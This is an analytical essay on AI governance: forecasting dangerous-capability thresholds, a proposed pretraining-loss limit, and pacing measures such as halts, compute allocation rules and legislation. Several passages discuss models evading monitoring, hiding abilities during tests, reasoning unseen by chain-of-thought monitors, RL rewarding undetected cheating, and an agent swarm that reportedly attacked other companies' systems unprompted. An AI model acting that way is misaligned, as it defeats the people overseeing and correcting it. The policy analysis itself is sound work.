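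Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her forecast in case the recent speed-up was real. She gave a 20% chance of a figure above 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

Only some of these forecasts concern abilities that would trigger a safeguard. Mathematics isn't dangerous in itself, but several companies have thresholds for accelerating AI research, which the last row covers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months before METR's report, even their most aggressive forecaster gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance. They all now expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, the most aggressive of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A company that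 relied on the August forecast would have lost a year or more of its expected notice in one revision.

Forecasts for hacking would have gone wrong in the same way. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that its fitted curve is not a prediction. But anyone who had used the eight-month doubling time from November 2025 to forecast that a threshold was twelve months away would have had to shorten that estimate to seven months in February. Mythos Preview then exceeded the new trend too.

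OpenAI's own warnings were more accurate. In 2025 it warned twice that its models were approaching the High level, first for biology and then for hacking. It was right both times, but the warnings came only one and two months ahead. OpenAI could see its unreleased models, which helps much more with forecasting a few months ahead than the year or more that some safeguards need.

None of these sources checks a dated forecast of AI's ability to help with biological weapons against a result from at least a year later. They therefore provide little evidence about how well forecasts work for the threshold that companies have worried about longest.

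### When the forecast is wrong

Forecasts fail when a trend breaks, which is when a company most needs the warning. The trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss broke in 2026, while broad capability indexes stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR is still trying to explain the mismatch. Some abilities may also appear suddenly while average progress stays smooth.

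A forecaster can allow for a break in the trend without knowing when it will come. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress doubles in speed, which would cut the median in the first example from 18 months to 9 and the standard deviation from 8 to 4. The chance of crossing within twelve months is then 0.8 × 23% + 0.2 × 77%, or about 34%. That would trigger preparation even if *q* were 30%. A 20% chance is not an alarmist assumption, since Epoch AI found a clear break when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by late 2026.

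Allowing for breaks leads to earlier starts and more false alarms. With *q* at 10%, the typical safeguard in the first example would be ready ten months before anyone needed it. This does little harm if the company just pays its engineers sooner. It does more harm if the safeguard goes out of date or slows everyone's work, as strict security around the weights can. The company could hire staff and design such controls when the forecast reaches 10%, then wait to switch them on until a test gives a warning.

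A halt is much harder to justify on a forecast. If a company stopped development for twelve months at the same 10% signal, nine times out of ten its models wouldn't have crossed the threshold in that time anyway. Companies do best to use forecasts to decide when to prepare, and to base any decision to stop on test results.

Developers might also forecast in their own favour. Todd found that company leaders were the only group that mostly predicted progress too soon, and only by a little. But investors reward leaders for saying that powerful AI is close, whereas under a forecast trigger the same statement creates work for the company. Karnofsky described strong pressure at Anthropic to conclude that models had not crossed a threshold, and such pressure can influence a forecast more easily than a test result.

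The company could also avoid the trigger without changing its median. In the first example, a standard deviation of 8 months gives a 23% chance of crossing within twelve. If the company claimed to be more certain and used 4 months, the chance would fall to 7%, below the trigger. Reviewers therefore need to check the width of the forecast interval as well as the median.

Outside forecasters have less reason to skew their forecasts, but they usually know less because they can't see unreleased models or training plans unless the company shows them. Even when METR had that access at Anthropic, redactions kept other forecasters from building on what it saw. Companies could instead give several outside forecasters the same confidential information and publish only their probabilities, which would reveal much less to competitors.

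Scoring past forecasts would expose a bias, whatever its cause. A company could easily copy Lifland and Kokotajlo's method, which divides the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace. If progress has run at 1.5 times the pace a company predicted, an 18-month median should become 12 months, and the developer in the example has an even chance of being late.

A company crosses too few thresholds for its forecasts to be scored on those alone, so it would also have to predict test results three or six months ahead. The tests would then need to still measure capabilities reliably when the forecast date arrives. METR considers its time horizons unreliable above 16 hours, and Cotra doubted that her colleagues could write new tasks fast enough to keep up with models through 2026. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving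 rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

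## Limits based on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, a network's average error in predicting text before post-training, has stayed useful longer than most benchmarks. Testers don't have to keep writing harder tasks for it, because no model predicts text perfectly. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use it to decide when to hold back.

### The proposal

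Pachocki thinks of a language model as a compressor. Prediction and compression are the same skill, because a program that can guess most of a text needs to store only the parts it gets wrong. In his view, other AI methods mostly use the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text, and surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression.

He therefore wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to pass the first limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then agree on another limit and another milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Before anyone uses the next generation of models, he also wants developers to have shared rules for testing them and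 for attacking each other's safety arguments.

Pachocki didn't name a figure for the first limit. The obvious candidate is the range from 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, where he expects further transformative abilities. He doesn't know what they will be, and says today's tests may not cover them. He also expects current alignment checks to become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

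An ordinary capability threshold works only if someone has identified the danger in advance and a test detects it. Pachocki's limit would stop a developer from training a more powerful model until tools for understanding it existed, even if nobody could predict what the model would do.

### Why loss is attractive as an early signal

A developer can measure loss at every checkpoint during pretraining, before reinforcement learning has added any skills. Before paying for a planned run, it can also use smaller training runs to predict the final loss and whether it would cross the limit.

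Measuring pretraining loss requires no elicitation, since there is no scaffold to improve or token budget to raise. It is also precise. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the tokens are roughly independent, a sample of 10 million tokens gives the average to within about 0.001, which is small compared with the last step in OpenAI's series, 0.029. A model's score on 400 hacking tasks, by comparison, can easily be off by several percentage points.

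A limit on loss therefore makes *T*, *E* and *u* all very small in the margin formula. The developer learns the number almost at once, has little to argue about, and is unlikely to underestimate it by accident.

Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms and data, which a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations does not. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks loss is much better than raw compute for this reason, though he isn't sure it is the right measure for a limit. Loss reflects these improvements whether people or AI agents found them.

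### The difficulties Pachocki names

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself raises. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it is only distantly related to tests that people can act on, it does not measure progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Losses are hard to compare across companies partly because their tokenizers differ. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters of code equally well, each with a total loss of 190. If one company's tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 400, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.475. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit that ignored this difference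 would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit.

Dividing the total error by the number of characters solves this problem, and both models in the example then score 0.19. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy and that they hadn't made a specific proposal yet. Larsen and colleagues think a neutral third party could build a shared set of test texts fairly easily.

Until someone does, each company would need a limit on its own scale, and limits that look equal could restrict the companies very differently. If both companies agreed to let their loss fall by no more than another 0.03, OpenAI would reach the limit in about ten weeks at its 2026 rate, while Anthropic would take more than eight months.

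Pretraining loss is also far removed from concrete dangers, which is harder to fix. A loss of 0.70 doesn't show whether a model can break into a hospital's network or help someone make a pathogen, so engineers would still need capability tests to design safeguards. Larsen and colleagues see this mainly as a problem of choosing when to apply the limit, and it doesn't worry them much because they think developers should slow down now anyway.

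The unknown floor makes it hard to judge how much a limit allows. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to effective compute raised to the power −0.15:

*L* − *L*₀ ∝ *C*^(−0.15)

Lowering the loss from 0.732 (the loss of OpenAI's unreleased November model) to 0.70 takes about 2.7 times as much effective compute if the floor *L*₀ is 0.50, and about 27 times as much if it is 0.65. The same limit could therefore be one ordinary training run away or several years away, and a company would find out which only by watching progress slow down.

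Progress outside pretraining is the most serious of the four. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned governments that their planned rules assumed AI would improve through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores are 127 and 149, so a limit based on loss could miss a gain of 22 points. That is about a year and a half of progress at the 15 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier after April 2024.

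Suppose developers had agreed in early 2024 not to train any model with a pretraining loss below 0.90 on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI could still have made GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose losses are all just above 0.90. It could not have made GPT-4.5, which has a loss of 0.876, even though GPT-4.5, with a score of 137, is weaker than o3.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve. He shares much of Pachocki's aim. He wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build better AI systems and people lose track of the process, and he offered to work with OpenAI on common measures. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them.

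Pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, and Anthropic's models show this as clearly as OpenAI's. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The first came out in June 2024 and the last in February 2025, so Anthropic's models improved by 10 points in eight months. That is 15 points a year, which keeps up with the industry-wide trend.

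Kaplan next objects that a company can change its measured loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the evaluation. OpenAI measures loss on code. A company that wanted a higher loss could move some of the code from pretraining to a later stage of training. The finished model might be just as good at programming, but the measurement would come too early to show it. A rule would therefore have to define where pretraining ends.

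The last objection is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it can reward cheating that the developer fails to notice. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

Whether this shift would make models less safe is disputed. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. By contrast, much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o came from reasoning step by step in text, which a monitor can at least read.

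If draganover is right, a limit on loss would slow the growth of unwritten reasoning, which makes models harder to monitor, so it would fit Pachocki's proposed milestone well. That doesn't fully answer Kaplan, because written reasoning is useful to a monitor only while it is honest, and heavy reinforcement learning could make it less so. In addition, draganover argues that unwritten reasoning can increase further in looped transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design. Companies could help settle whether draganover is right about loss by publishing each model's loss and the length of tasks it can do without written reasoning. OpenAI has already published the relationship between the two.

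Kaplan's alternative is to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more directly related to the dangers than loss is, but they are harder to measure. Models are nearing the maximum score on many benchmarks, a model that can evade monitoring might hide that ability in a test, and the estimated research speed-up still had a wide range after METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

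The two proposals are compatible, since Pachocki also asked for "other measurements". Developers could stop at whichever limit they reached first. In the example from 2024, adding a capability limit of 145 to the loss limit of 0.90 would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. OpenAI would have learned during pretraining that GPT-4.5 had reached a limit, but it would have learned this about o3 only after reinforcement learning, so some of the early warning would have been lost.

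### Progress at a fixed loss

The comparisons so far involve a handful of models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the effect more systematically, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Because the weights are public, he could run every model on the same texts and correct for their different tokenizers.

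He then fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

ECI = β₀ + β₁*L* + β₂*t*

Here *L* is the loss of the base model, before post-training, and *t* is the finished model's release date. The coefficient β₁ shows how much the score rises as loss falls. β₂ shows how much higher a model scores if it comes out a year later with the same loss, which is what matters for a limit. Ivanov found that β₂ was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

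Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If this ratio held for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at best cut the speed of progress roughly in half.

Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The choice of test material made little difference to the estimate, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve is an artefact of testing on code. Restricting the analysis to one company's models could change the estimate more, though 52% stayed within the error range.

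The estimate may be too low or too high for closed models. A company that could no longer improve pretraining would put more people and chips into post-training, which could speed up progress at a fixed loss, a concern Ivanov himself raises. But some open-weight developers probably train on the outputs of leading closed models, so part of what looks like progress at a fixed loss may come from better pretraining at another company. A limit that covered every company would remove that source of progress.

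The regression also compares models that companies chose to release when no limit applied, so it can't show how long gains would continue if every company had to keep reusing base models of the same quality. Post-training might run into diminishing returns.

OpenAI's models provide a rough check on Ivanov's estimate. GPT-5.2 came out a year after the full version of o1 and scored almost 10 points higher, with little improvement in pretraining loss. That rate is a little under two-thirds of the frontier trend, which is within Ivanov's range. But if the comparison starts with GPT-4o in May 2024, scores rose by 25 points in 19 months, as fast as the frontier. The longer period includes the switch to reasoning models, which came before all the models in Ivanov's sample. His estimate therefore describes steady improvement after that switch and doesn't account for the possibility of another such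 change.

### Gaming the measure

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies agree not to train models with lower loss for at least the next few months. They think companies could game this agreement. Their example is a model that could do almost anything except write the letter "Z". It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single "Z" in the test text makes its average loss infinite.

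An auditor would catch that immediately. It would be much less obvious if a company made its model give the correct token half the probability it should on one token in fourteen. This would raise the model's loss by about 0.05 (ln 2 divided by 14), enough to hide almost four months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate. The company could restore most of the lost skill in post-training.

Companies normally compete to make loss as low as possible, so researchers have had little reason to look for this kind of cheating. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the pretraining code and inspect the data. The auditors might also train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities come back.

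Some cases would be hard to judge even with full access. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, because it thinks that works better. The model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction might then be worse even though the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. The auditors would need authority to decide such cases, and Pachocki doesn't specify who would have it.

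Commenting on Davidmanheim's forum post, Zach Stein-Perlman thinks a company could easily raise its loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that such deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to game.

### Overhang

A limit on the models that companies train doesn't stop their researchers from finding better ways to train them. The unused discoveries build up as an overhang, and once the limit ends, a company can apply them all at once. Before then, someone could also steal or leak them, which would give a developer outside the agreement a sudden boost.

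If gw is right that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply this year because of a backlog of research and spare chips, that is an example of an overhang, though not one caused by a limit.

Other ways of slowing AI also create overhangs. If companies move chips away from capabilities research, they can move them back later. If they delay using finished models, they build up a stock of stronger models ready to use. Pachocki's limit would create less overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because companies could continue post-training and would use the resulting improvements as they found them.

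Larsen and colleagues would like the proposal much more if it also limited research into better pretraining methods. Such a limit would be harder to enforce than one on training runs, because researchers can test some ideas on a few chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's preferred approach, which instead restricts the computing power available for capabilities research.

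They still support a limit on loss, even in its simple form. They argue that an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Developers might also keep the limit or loosen it gradually, which would avoid a sudden release. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming, and the industry to amend the rule as it learns. The limit doesn't capture progress from post-training, which makes it incomplete but not harmful, unless companies treat it as a substitute for stronger measures. They think having any real standard in place is probably worth that risk.

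Stein-Perlman is less convinced, partly because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If the milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, someone has to decide what counts as a successor and how well it must work. Companies could lift the limit whenever they wanted if the milestone were vague. A demanding milestone might keep the limit in place for years, and companies would then come under the same pressure that led Anthropic to give up its general promise to pause.

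### What a limit would and would not delay

The developer discussed earlier has a 24-point safety margin and needs nineteen months' notice. Its models now improve by 29 points a year, and the table applies Ivanov's estimate and its confidence interval to that pace.

| Share of progress that continues under the limit | Points a year | How long the 24-point margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no limit) | 29 | 10 months |
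| 75% | 21.8 | 13 months |
| 52% | 15.1 | 19 months |
| 35% | 10.2 | 28 months |

Under the central estimate, the limit restores almost exactly as much notice as the developer had planned for. At 75%, it leaves just enough time to decide and build if the warning comes on the first possible day.

These figures apply only once a company reaches the limit. A first limit of 0.70, for example, would not hold OpenAI back until its loss had fallen from 0.732 to that level. The figures also describe average capability, while the gains from reinforcement learning are largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A limit on loss would therefore probably slow progress in hacking less than average, and progress in reasoning that a model does not write out more than average.

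A limit on pretraining loss might not delay automated AI research much either. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That model could then look for ways to build smarter systems without lowering the loss.

Scaffolding, larger token budgets and teams of agents would keep making existing models more capable. Developers outside the agreement would also catch up. If the leaders slowed to 15.1 points a year while the best open-weight models kept improving at 29 points a year, the open-weight models would close an 8-point gap in about seven months. That is an extreme case, because open-weight developers can distill the leaders' models and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed.

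When the limit ends, the overhang threatens the safety margin. Suppose the limit holds for a year while pretraining research continues at full speed. The developer's models gain about 15 points instead of 29, leaving up to 14 points that could be released when the limit is lifted. If a single training run released them all, the gain would be more than twice the biggest step in Anthropic's recent series and would use up more than half of the 24-point margin at once. Pachocki's idea of successive limits could prevent this if the steps were small. For example, the same progress could be released in four steps of 3.5 points, each followed by a new round of tests.

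## Slowing development so that safeguards can catch up

A limit on pretraining loss slows only one source of progress. Other proposals would slow capability growth as a whole, which people in the field now call pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to mean controlling when developers in a country build AI above a specified capability level.

The margin formula multiplies every delay by the growth rate *g*, so slower growth reduces the margin a safeguard needs even if it takes twelve months to build and nobody can build it faster.

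### Halts, speed limits and pauses

A conditional halt begins when a model reaches a threshold and ends when the safeguards are ready, as in the delay clause of an if-then commitment. A standing speed limit applies whether or not anyone has found a danger. An unconditional pause stops capability growth without waiting for a test result.

The table shows the margin for the developer in the earlier example, with capability doubling every four months.

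| Policy | Safety margin |
|---|---|
| No slowing | 27-fold |
| Speed limit that halves growth | 5.2-fold |
| Halt at the warning level | 3.4-fold |
| Both | 1.8-fold |

A halt triggered by capability tests does slightly better than a speed limit on development, but only if the tests catch the warning signs and the company halts as promised. A speed limit gives everyone more time even when the tests miss something.

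A developer that paused unconditionally until its safeguards were ready would need no margin. But it would have to know which safeguards to build, and some, such as protecting weights against the most capable states, could take years. A short, fixed pause does much less. Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. At a four-month doubling time, six weeks of progress amounts to a factor of 1.3, and this delay probably holds back less than that because post-training continues.

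### What each mechanism measures and how a company could evade it

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project suggest starting with computing power. Each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. Outside auditors with extensive access to the company would check the split. The company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety research, so it would have little reason to hide capabilities work there, where competitors could read it. The auditors therefore wouldn't have to judge which experiments count as safety research.

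Suppose a company now uses half its compute for capabilities research. Cutting that share to 5% would reduce the compute for this research tenfold. If research output rises with the square root of compute, as Cotra assumed, output would fall to about a third. But if the company's total compute triples every year, 5% of it will equal the amount originally used for capabilities research in about two years. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capabilities directly, for instance with Epoch's index and some private tests, and to adjust the minimums. A company might still get around the minimums by selling cheap access to a friendly start-up that does research on the company's behalf.

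They would instead let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. With models improving by 29 points a year, researchers would be working with models about 22 points behind the newest, compared with about 5 points under a 60-day wait. In November 2026, the newest permitted models would have dated from February, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. These figures overstate the setback, because staff have since learned to get more out of any model.

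The date training ended is easy to record, but auditors would find it harder to tell which of the staff's uses of models are AI research. For example, an engineer could ask the newest model a general mathematics question and use the answer in the next training run. A company could also train an old model on a new one's outputs, so the rule would have to restart the waiting period after any further training.

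Governments could instead cap the number of operations used in a training run. Such a cap is simple, and auditors could check it against records of chip use. But like the compute thresholds in current laws, it would allow better models every year as algorithms improved, and a company could shift its effort to scaffolding or better data.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested limits on research compute in September, but Parekh reports that he now prefers capability thresholds. Under this approach, a qualified agency could block the training or deployment of a model that passed a threshold without matching gains in safety and security. Amodei argues that this rewards companies for making models safer, whereas a compute cap only slows companies down. But to block a training run before it starts, the agency would need a forecast of the model's capabilities, and the company would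 supply most of the data.

A limit on capability growth comes closest to what the margin formula requires, but it is hard to enforce precisely. Suppose the limit is 15 points a year, a company's models improve by 20 points a year, and a comparison between two models can be off by 5.5 points. The company would have to break the limit for about 13 months before the excess was larger than the possible error. It could also submit a checkpoint from before the final post-training for testing, so inspectors would need access to the models that staff use.

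Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk instead of capability. Independent assessors would estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and the government would set a maximum, for example less than a 1% existential risk per month. A company with strong evidence of safety could then advance quickly, and companies would have a reason to agree on safer but less efficient methods. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and it is very permissive. A company that ran a 1% risk every month would accumulate a risk of about 11% in a year, and three such companies would together accumulate about 30%. Nobody can measure such risks to within a percentage point. Lifland and colleagues also concede that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse this system more easily than the simpler rules.

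### What companies have done and what they have only proposed

Pacing AI development became a mainstream position in the industry in July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. A day later, the letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories, who included senior executives, wanted to be able to slow down if it became necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

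Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and argued that companies must slow down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems without anyone asking them to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

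In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use.
- Governments or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A waiting period would apply before a much more capable model could help to improve its successors.
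- Capability thresholds would hold back models whose safety and security had not kept up.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as the systems become more capable and independent. It also asks lawmakers to authorise further measures in advance, starting with more testing and monitoring and going as far as restricting access to computing power. That would shorten the decision time *E*, because a government that found a danger wouldn't have to pass a law before acting.

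Two Democrats and a Republican in Congress are preparing the SAFE AI Act, outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the discussion draft as the first bill to address pacing directly. Under the draft, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing models. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

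The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. Two rival bills would also let the government block dangerous models, but neither contains a comparable limit on growth.

| Measure | Whose | Status in early December 2026 |
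|---|---|---|
| Pause in training the most capable models | OpenAI | Took place in September |
| Delay in pretraining the next model, from November to January or later | Anthropic | In effect |
| Pause in general releases of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Anthropic | In effect |
| 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Anthropic | Adopted as an experiment |
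| Shared limits on capability, raised only as safeguards prove themselves | OpenAI | Proposal, with no enforcer |
| Five principles for legislation | Amodei | Proposal |
| Graduated limits on autonomous research and advance authority over compute | Microsoft | Proposal |
| Limits on capability growth | SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft |
| Compute minimums or a nine-month lag | AI Futures Project | Proposal |

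Every measure that companies have adopted is voluntary. Parekh notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Even so, Anthropic has accepted delays and moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is moving more than 100 others. Reassigning staff this way slows *g* and may shorten *S*.

### The benefits that a delay would postpone

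Amodei himself argues for speed. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so each year of delay would mean more deaths from diseases that could have been cured. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose safe AI would bring 50 equally valuable years of benefits, and a year's delay would lose one of them. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of losing all the benefits by more than two percentage points. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, puts the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%. If he is right, a year's delay that removed a fifth of that risk would be worth it. Someone who thinks the total risk is below 2% would reject the delay however well companies used it.

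Amodei thinks developers could now make good use of the time a slowdown would give them. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. An overhang, in which progress jumps once the slowdown ends, could undo some of that benefit.

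### Rivals who do not slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that companies might all prefer a slower race, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. In this race, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

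The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this reasoning. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if loss of control is six model generations away, six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days. Gould and Bostock's simulation produced an even shorter delay. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop unconditionally, even if its competitors don't. Opponents of a unilateral stop worry that it would leave the frontier to less careful developers. Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its general promise to pause.

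A law could solve the problem among American companies by binding them all, but it wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. He opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing the leading American developers would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. The short lag between leading models and open-weight ones supports this, since cheaper training alone can't explain why the lag is so short.

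The strength of this reply depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying, which nobody has measured. In the earlier example, where the leaders slowed from 29 points a year to 15, followers who didn't slow at all caught up in about seven months. If half their progress depended on the leaders, they would slow to 22 points a year and take about 14 months to catch up. Copying therefore extends the time available, but unless it accounts for nearly all of the followers' progress, a domestic slowdown can't last indefinitely.

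Governments can also lengthen that time. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Both support three bills on chip exports. Mowshowitz also argues that when Anthropic races to stay ahead so that its rivals will copy its safety practices, it pushes them to race as well.

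### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, citing treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company gave few specifics but acknowledged that all the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, criticizes Anthropic for understating "the extraordinary barriers" to controlling such systems.

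Limits on AI training are harder to verify than limits on missiles, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. A rule that companies must use all their compute to serve customers is easier to check than a subtler one, since any large training run breaks it and auditors don't have to decide what the run was for. Lifland and colleagues recommend such a rule only as a stopgap. They think the US government could impose some form of pacing on American companies today with little preparation, though more preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

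Checking compliance in China is much harder because embedded evaluators need the host's cooperation. Amodei therefore treats global coordination as a separate step and would keep export controls while pursuing it.

### Who would gain power

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set its pace, because Anthropic is winning. Trent says more bluntly that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "functions like a moat".

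The objection that slowing development protects incumbents applies to some mechanisms more than others. If every company may improve by at most 15 points a year, a company that is 10 points behind can never catch up while the leader uses its full allowance. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. Lawmakers who want to avoid protecting incumbents could therefore choose a ceiling that rises in steps, or let companies behind the frontier improve faster until they reach it.

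Companies can also gain by writing weak rules. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than an existing proposal and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Amodei's November principles are considerably stronger, but the episode is a good reason to judge companies by the text they give lawmakers.

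A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wants to take the decision away from companies, and in a September letter to the Senate it asked for independent audits and binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies" (ARI, 2026). This answers Karpf's objection but would give officials a great deal of power. Parekh describes Amodei's second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train. Officials could use such a power to punish companies they dislike or reward friendly ones, so Amodei asks for a defined administrative process instead of secret, arbitrary decisions.

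### Whether pacing completes if-then commitments or replaces them

Amodei's capability thresholds are a kind of if-then commitment. If a model reaches a certain level without adequate safeguards, its developer must hold it back. The main change is that an agency could enforce the delay, even when competitors were close behind and the company would rather continue. On this view, pacing fixes the part of the original design that failed at Anthropic, where the delay clause became conditional as models approached the higher thresholds.

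Other critics think it was a mistake to wait for a trigger. Some of them argued in 2023 for slowing progress by limiting the compute used in training runs. They point out that tests have rarely shown clearly whether a model crossed a threshold, and that people spent years designing tests and promises when they could have been persuading governments to act. They argue that even a modest early slowdown would have made later ones easier to arrange. Defenders answer that governments had little interest in slowing AI in 2023, and that a pause then would have sacrificed useful research and barely reduced the risk.

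The two sides disagree mainly about what should happen while the evidence is unclear. Under a typical if-then commitment, development continues until a test gives a reason to stop, even if tests are slow or inconclusive. Anthropic partly reversed this default for biological weapons when it added safeguards because it could not rule out the danger. A standing speed limit extends the same caution to development itself. It would have applied throughout the months when people disagreed about whether the pace of progress at Anthropic had already doubled.

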